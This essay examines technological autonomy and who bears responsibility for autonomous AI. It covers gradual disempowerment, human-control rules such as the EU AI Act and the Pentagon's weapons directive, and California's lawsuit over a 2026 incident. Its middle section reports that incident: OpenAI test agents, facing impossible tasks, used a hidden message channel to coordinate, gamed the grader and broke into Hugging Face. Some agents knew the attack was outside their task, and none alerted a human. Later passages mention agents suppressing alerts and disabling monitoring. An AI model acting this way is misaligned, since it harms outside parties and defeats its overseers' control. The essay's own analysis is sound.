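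The claim that nobody can redirect technology is also too strong. Heystee repeats Ellul's view that atomic research had to produce the bomb before it could supply energy. But a reactor was running in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and Canada and Japan have nuclear power without ever building a bomb. The Chicago reactor was part of the American bomb project, but that was because a government at war was paying for it. Heystee also concedes in a footnote that society could change direction if enough individuals resisted. If so, people could regain control through resistance, although that may be very difficult.

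Heystee is more convincing about what the warnings leave out. A company could build an AI system that obeyed every instruction, and competition might still push everyone towards a way of life that few would have chosen. Heystee notes that the Center for AI Safety describes this kind of competition. The two worries are compatible, and Heystee accepts that a rogue superintelligence could also be a real threat.

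### Losing control without a rogue machine

*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) considers a slow loss of control more plausible than a sudden takeover by a single machine. People might not realise what was happening until society depended almost entirely on AI and they could no longer easily take back control of decisions. One reason is that AI may pursue what people can measure instead of what they value. For example, police might use AI to make a town safer and later find that it had improved *reported* safety by discouraging complaints and hiding failures.

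In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop this idea into a general argument about institutions:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will increasingly supply what they now need from people.
3. Competition favours the firms and states that rely on AI most.
4. Institutions will therefore have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them.

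In this argument, every machine could be a tool that does what its owner asks and has no ends of its own. The economy as a whole would still gain ontological autonomy, because it could carry on without people taking part.

The argument requires only the modest claim that people have some power over institutions that need them, and would lose that power if the institutions stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a better reason than most to care about whether institutions depend on people.

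Some evidence supports the first premise. Governments that live on oil money instead of taxes often pay less attention to their citizens. But Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found a great deal of oil in 1969, is still a democracy and keeps much of the oil income in a public fund. This suggests, against the argument, that votes and shared ownership can protect people after institutions stop needing their work, provided that people secure both beforehand.

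The reply may not be enough, because Norway's government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and a government that used AI for all these jobs would not. The courts that protect people's shares and votes also need somebody to enforce their rulings. Still, the argument has an advantage over Heystee's because it describes a change that people could measure, such as by tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from taxing work or how many official decisions a person can still reverse. If these figures stayed steady while AI spread, that would be evidence against the argument.

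### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what the agents had done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

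OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other method. But the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a system meant for installing software, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

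Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the answers. They didn't just submit them, because they had read a paper about the test and believed a grader would check how they had got each answer. They hoped to learn how the grading worked from material on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Many of the agents recognised in their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do, that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking, and added, "We should continue." At least one other refused to take part. METR searched the records and found between three and six agents that had considered telling a human, but none did.

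An earlier warning came on 4 July, when agents' heavy use of the same system caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased earlier messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were leaving each other messages again by the next day. The attack accelerated on 11 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

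The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to do most of the reading. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The percentages in the report therefore deserve some caution.

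### What each reading makes of it

The tool reading fits many of these facts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presented the incident as evidence of how aggressively AI agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader or its code. On this view, OpenAI ran a faulty test in an insecure environment, and the remedy is better engineering. OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks, isolate the agents properly and keep on its filters against hacking, which METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. It could also give agents a way to report problems. One agent that noticed a serious breach considered notifying someone but concluded that there was no user to tell.

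Axios' description is not quite right, because the agents did more than follow orders too eagerly. OpenAI had given them a task and a rule against using other methods, and they broke the rule to get a passing score. Nobody had told them to value the score above the task. They presumably acquired that aim in training.

Someone who regards AI as an agent would emphasise this aim and the agents' willingness to help each other. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the message board for permission. When another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, the first dropped the idea, accepting a limit on its conduct from other agents rather than from OpenAI.

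The agents may not have chosen these aims, though. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they treated each other's requests as instructions. The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could have switched them off at any time, but it did not know that it needed to.

If the agent reading is right, fixing one test will not be enough, because similar aims will appear in other settings. Developers would have to change how they train agents or, as Aguirre proposes, not build such agents until they can control them. One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one we will get, on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

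Hipólito and Podosky's approach focuses on OpenAI's decisions. The company restarted the tests three days after the outage and launched tens of thousands of agents. Hugging Face had no say in this but suffered the attack. OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed the questions that the investigators could examine, and it removed some details from their report, including some about how it had trained the main model. The remedy would be outside authority over such decisions. California has since sued the company. Outside authority would help if a more cautious owner would have run fewer agents or watched them more closely. But OpenAI did not want the attack, so its motives cannot be the whole explanation.

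Heystee would probably point out that each problem called for more technology. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI to study what other AI had done. Kulveit and colleagues might add that people are already delegating oversight. The remedy at this level is rules for every developer, so that no company loses by being careful. But METR does not say whether competition influenced OpenAI's decision to restart, so this reading has the least direct evidence.

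### Which facts could decide

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving the same agents only tasks they could solve and seeing whether they still cheated and attacked outsiders. If they stopped, the faulty test would be a large part of the cause. But about 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal OpenAI model that the company has since deactivated and closed to researchers. METR could not question it, and anyone who repeated the test with another model would learn less.

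How the agents acquired their aims is just as important. The first reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR later found that about 60% of the 100 agents it examined mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Neither figure explains why the agents cared so much about passing. If OpenAI had rewarded them in training for passing by any means, it could correct this as a manufacturer corrects a defect. If the same aims persisted under very different training, the agent reading would be much stronger. METR's investigation did not cover training, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent inquiries to do so.

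Whether OpenAI's use of its power is to blame depends on what its managers knew on 7 July. The company has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If managers knew this and understood the danger, they put other people at risk. If nobody had worked out what the agents were doing, putting different people in charge might have made little difference.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, so one company's carelessness is unlikely to explain them all. Competition might explain them, but so might the similar ways in which the companies train their models. Better evidence that competition is to blame would be a company that knew how to prevent such incidents but dropped the precautions because its rivals did not take them.

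More than one of these explanations could be true, and some remedies would work regardless of which are. If OpenAI had kept the agents from reaching each other and the internet, they could not have attacked Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to do. But isolation suits tests better than ordinary work. An agent that books travel or repairs software for a customer has to reach other people's systems, and its developer has to know what it will do there.

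## Who is responsible for an autonomous technology, and what can be done about it?

When an autonomous technology does harm, its makers have two excuses. They can say that technology develops by itself, so nobody could have prevented the harm, or that they only supplied a tool and somebody else misused it. In *Technology: Autonomous or Neutral*, the philosopher Hans Oberdiek pointed out that these excuses rely on opposite views of technology, but both free scientists and engineers from responsibility.

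Oberdiek rejects both Ellul's theory and the view that technology is neutral. He objects that Ellul's theory seems to explain so much that it explains nothing, and that it treats technology like a person. He also argues that technologies are not neutral because they embody the values of particular people, institutions or classes. However, someone can accept either view and still reject the excuse that goes with it.

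### Testing the two excuses

The first excuse amounts to this argument:

1. Technology would have developed in much the same way whatever any engineer did.
2. People are responsible only for what they could have prevented.
3. Engineers are therefore not responsible for what they invent.

The second premise is false because people can be responsible for their part in something that would have happened without them. Suppose a gang of robbers has several willing drivers, and one of them drives the getaway car. He is responsible for his part in the robbery even though another driver would have replaced him. Engineers also decide many details that the first premise leaves open. Even if somebody was bound to invent the driverless car, its makers could still choose not to sell one with bad brakes. An engineer who is easy to replace may achieve little by refusing a job alone, but that is a reason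 to refuse together with colleagues.

The second excuse is that only users are responsible, because a neutral tool does good or harm only through its use. But makers can be responsible for harm they should have foreseen, whether or not their product favours anyone's values. A ladder is about as neutral as a technology can be, yet if a rung snaps because the maker used rotten wood, we don't blame the person who climbed it. So Oberdiek's point about values is stronger than he needs to reject this excuse.

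Makers can less easily blame users as machines gain instrumental autonomy. The user of a hammer decides where every blow lands, whereas the user of a driverless car decides little more than the destination. The carmaker has decided much of the rest in advance, so the user is responsible for less.

Citizens, like engineers, can use the first excuse. The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011) quotes the historian Leo Marx, who wrote that treating technology as an all-purpose agent of change "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations". He thought that treating technology this way also made people feel more powerless. In *Views of Technology*, the physicist and theologian Ian Barbour defends a third view, that a technology's effects depend on the social context in which people design and use it. On this view, designers, users and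 the organisations with power over both can share responsibility.

### Designer, operator and owner

Funk and Coeckelbergh ask who is responsible when a robot fails to do its job and causes damage: the robot, the user, the engineer or the seller. They do not choose, but they give a reason to doubt that the robot could be responsible. People developed the word "responsibility", like "autonomy", for human agents in human societies. Calling a robot autonomous describes how it works and does not imply that it deserves blame. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never created that status.

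Responsibility then falls on the people who design, operate and own the machine. Suppose a garden robot floods a neighbour's cellar. The designer is responsible if a badly designed valve stuck open, the operator if he told the robot to keep watering during a storm, and the owner if she ignored a warning to replace a worn hose. More than one of them may be at fault, since a hose can be both badly designed and badly maintained.

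The person nearest the machine may get more of the blame than their control over it justifies. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a car that seldom needed her, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

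An organisation can reduce such disputes by naming the responsible people beforehand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect in September 2026. Under it, developers at the US Department of Defense remain fully accountable for code that AI writes for them and must treat it as unverified. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. This is fair as long as the developers have time to check the code, but if AI produces it faster than they can read it, they will be accountable for code they do not understand.

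### When nobody foresaw the harm

Blame usually depends on what people could have foreseen, and a machine that learns may do something that neither its designer nor its user expected. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap". He argued that the people who would normally answer for such a machine no longer have enough control over it to be blamed fairly.

The size of the responsibility gap depends on how precisely people must have foreseen a harm to be responsible for it. The owner of an aggressive dog knows that it may bite somebody, even without knowing whom or when. Similarly, a bank can know that its trading program could lose a great deal of money without predicting every trade. A maker who has no idea what a powerful machine might do should take that as a warning, and can be blamed for releasing it anyway. Drunk drivers are likewise responsible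 for having driven, even if they could not control the car by the time it crashed.

A gap in responsibility remains where even a careful maker would have had no reason to expect trouble. The law can still make someone compensate the victim, but this does not show that anyone deserves blame. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger must compensate anyone it injures, however good the cage was. A revised EU directive on defective products, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. It requires courts deciding whether a product was defective to consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

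### Direct and indirect control

To judge whether a designer or an operator could have prevented some harm, we need to know what kind of control each had. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared American rules for weapons and cars and distinguished two kinds of control. People have *direct control* if they can act on a system while it is running, and *indirect control* if they shaped its behaviour beforehand by designing and testing it so that others can rely on it.

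Direct control can be continuous, as when someone drives a car. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself but a person can override it, sometimes from a distance. When Firlej and Taeihagh wrote, California required companies testing cars without a driver on board to link those cars to remote operators, while Florida had stopped requiring a human driver in the vehicle. The federal Department of Transportation no longer assumed that a driver would be human, and relied mainly on voluntary safety standards.

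The power to override a machine may give a person very little control. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but has very little time to do it, and ask whether a human really controls it. If one person supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every two minutes, the supervisor has an average of six seconds for each decision. People also tend to accept a machine's decision even when it is wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*, and they may lose the skills they would need to take over. An American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who reflexively approves every strike the system recommends is exercising little, if any, judgment.

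Indirect control does not depend on anyone's reaction time, but it relies on good design and testing. Suppose testers run a machine 1,000 times without a serious failure. A machine that fails in 0.3% of runs would pass this test about one time in twenty, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. If people then used it a million times, it would fail about 3,000 times. This calculation assumes that the machine stays the same and that people use it under the test conditions. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning.

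The two kinds of control therefore work best together. A designer can make dangerous actions rare and give the operator a usable way to stop the ones that remain. But if the design leaves the operator too little time to stop an action, the designer bears most of the responsibility for the operator's failure to stop it.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers machine-based systems that work with "varying levels of autonomy". Its preamble explains that such systems have some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. This is instrumental autonomy at the device level, because the definition does not require a system to have ends of its own or to be able to exist without people.

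The Act combines both kinds of control for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU is introducing the Act in stages, with the duties for high-risk systems among the last. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

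The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended must stop the attack or get further input from them. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some supervised systems, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles, are exempt from this approval.

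The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper as saying that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. Commentators disagree about when people must exercise that judgment. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, commanders and operators must in practice be able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that the important judgment comes before anyone deploys the weapon, and that talk of a "loop" wrongly suggests continuous supervision. It also points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon.

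The directive supports parts of both readings. It requires that operators have clear procedures for switching functions off, but it has no general rule that someone must approve each target. A statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, therefore goes too far. The same statement places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is consistent with the directive, which requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

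The directive also excludes autonomous capabilities for use in cyberspace, so it would not cover a military AI agent that broke into computers, however little supervision the agent had.

The directive's wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The memorandum defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and correct it when necessary. It also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This shifts control from the manufacturer to the government, so the government should take more of the responsibility for correcting such a system once it is in use. A Senate committee has also proposed putting the standard of appropriate judgment into law. According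 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

Rules for responsible AI do not ensure that anyone monitors a system after deployment. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps to teach those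 principles had filled only three of its 10 posts. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is easier to arrange before deployment.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had written in August that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". In the complaint, Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument does not depend on denying OpenAI's statement. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*,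 Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed the company's culture.

The state attributes the agents' conduct to OpenAI through the company's own decisions. It does not have to prove that the agents had intentions, or that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. OpenAI also cannot easily blame a user, because the attack happened during the company's own tests, when OpenAI was the agents' designer, operator and owner.

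IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two legal claims against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were attacks. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

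The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The company has more to fear from the state's demands that it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and obey court orders about how it develops and tests its models.

California's evidence that the harm was foreseeable is also evidence that control is difficult. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites the company's own findings that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If OpenAI could not reliably control its agents, it may not be to blame for failing to stop them at the time.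 But, like the driver who should not have got into the car, it would still have to justify running them.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. This resembles the excuse that nobody steers technology, and it may not help the company, because each firm can foresee a problem that is known throughout its industry. Showing that other firms took no better precautions doesn't help much either. In an American case from 1932, the owners of two tugboats had not provided working radios, so the crews missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. That was a negligence case, and California's claims are different, but the reasoning applies to responsibility in general.

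### Remedies for technology as a whole

A judge can order OpenAI to test its models more safely, but cannot decide in such a case how far society should depend on AI. Writers who believe that technology as a whole is out of control have proposed different remedies. According to Son, Ellul saw little hope of reversing technique. He thought the only freedom left to people was to admit that they are not free and to practise an *ethics of non-power*, which means choosing not to do everything that technology makes possible. For example, an employer who could record every keystroke might choose not to.

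This seems inconsistent with Ellul's view that technique is not subject to moral judgment. The New Atlantis adds that, in his view, technique suppresses the conditions that a solution would need, even if people can govern individual technologies. The employer's refusal is still possible on this view, because it need not reverse technique as a whole. Ellul's ethics is therefore consistent with his diagnosis as advice to individuals, but it is less promising as a way to change society, because competitors who do record keystrokes may do better. Widespread refusal would address the cause, since he thought that technique gets its authority from people's acceptance of it, but his theory gives little reason to expect such refusal.

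Ellul's ethics also undermines the first of the two excuses. If people can refuse to do what technology allows, so can engineers, and those who go ahead have chosen to. The biologists who called for a halt to some of their own research in 1974 acted much as Ellul recommends, although they later resumed it under safety rules.

Winner, by contrast, blames people for letting technology get out of control by ignoring its political side. He compares technologies to laws, because both shape what people do. Son explains that Winner therefore proposed new forms of technology that are more flexible and give the public a larger role in developing them. This fits his view that technology is only semi-autonomous. Reverse adaptation is a problem for this proposal, because if large organisations can teach people to want what those organisations already supply, people who are consulted may ask for more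 of it.

Winner's partial answer is "epistemological Luddism". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines, but Winner suggests disconnecting a technology for a while to learn what people depend on and why. A school that went without computers for a month might discover which lessons needed them. The experiment is hardest to run on the systems people can least easily give up, because disconnecting a hospital's electricity, for example, would be much too dangerous.

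Richard Sclove developed Winner's proposal into design criteria for democratic technologies in *Democracy and Technology* (1995). He describes Ibieca, a Spanish village where piped water spared women the work of washing clothes at a shared basin but also ended their daily meetings there. He argues that because technologies can change a community in ways nobody voted for, citizens should judge them by their effects on democracy as well as by cost and convenience. Among other things, his criteria favour technologies that support cooperation and local self-government over those that support authoritarian relations.

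This remedy fits Sclove's diagnosis, because he thinks technologies shape society but doesn't deny that people can choose between them. But it may conflict with his commitment to democracy. If the women of Ibieca had voted, they might well have chosen the pipes even after hearing what they would lose, and a democrat would have to accept the result. Sclove partly avoids the problem by presenting his criteria as open to dispute, which makes them advice to voters rather than limits on what they may choose. With such advice, the villagers might have kept the pipes and also built a shared laundry.
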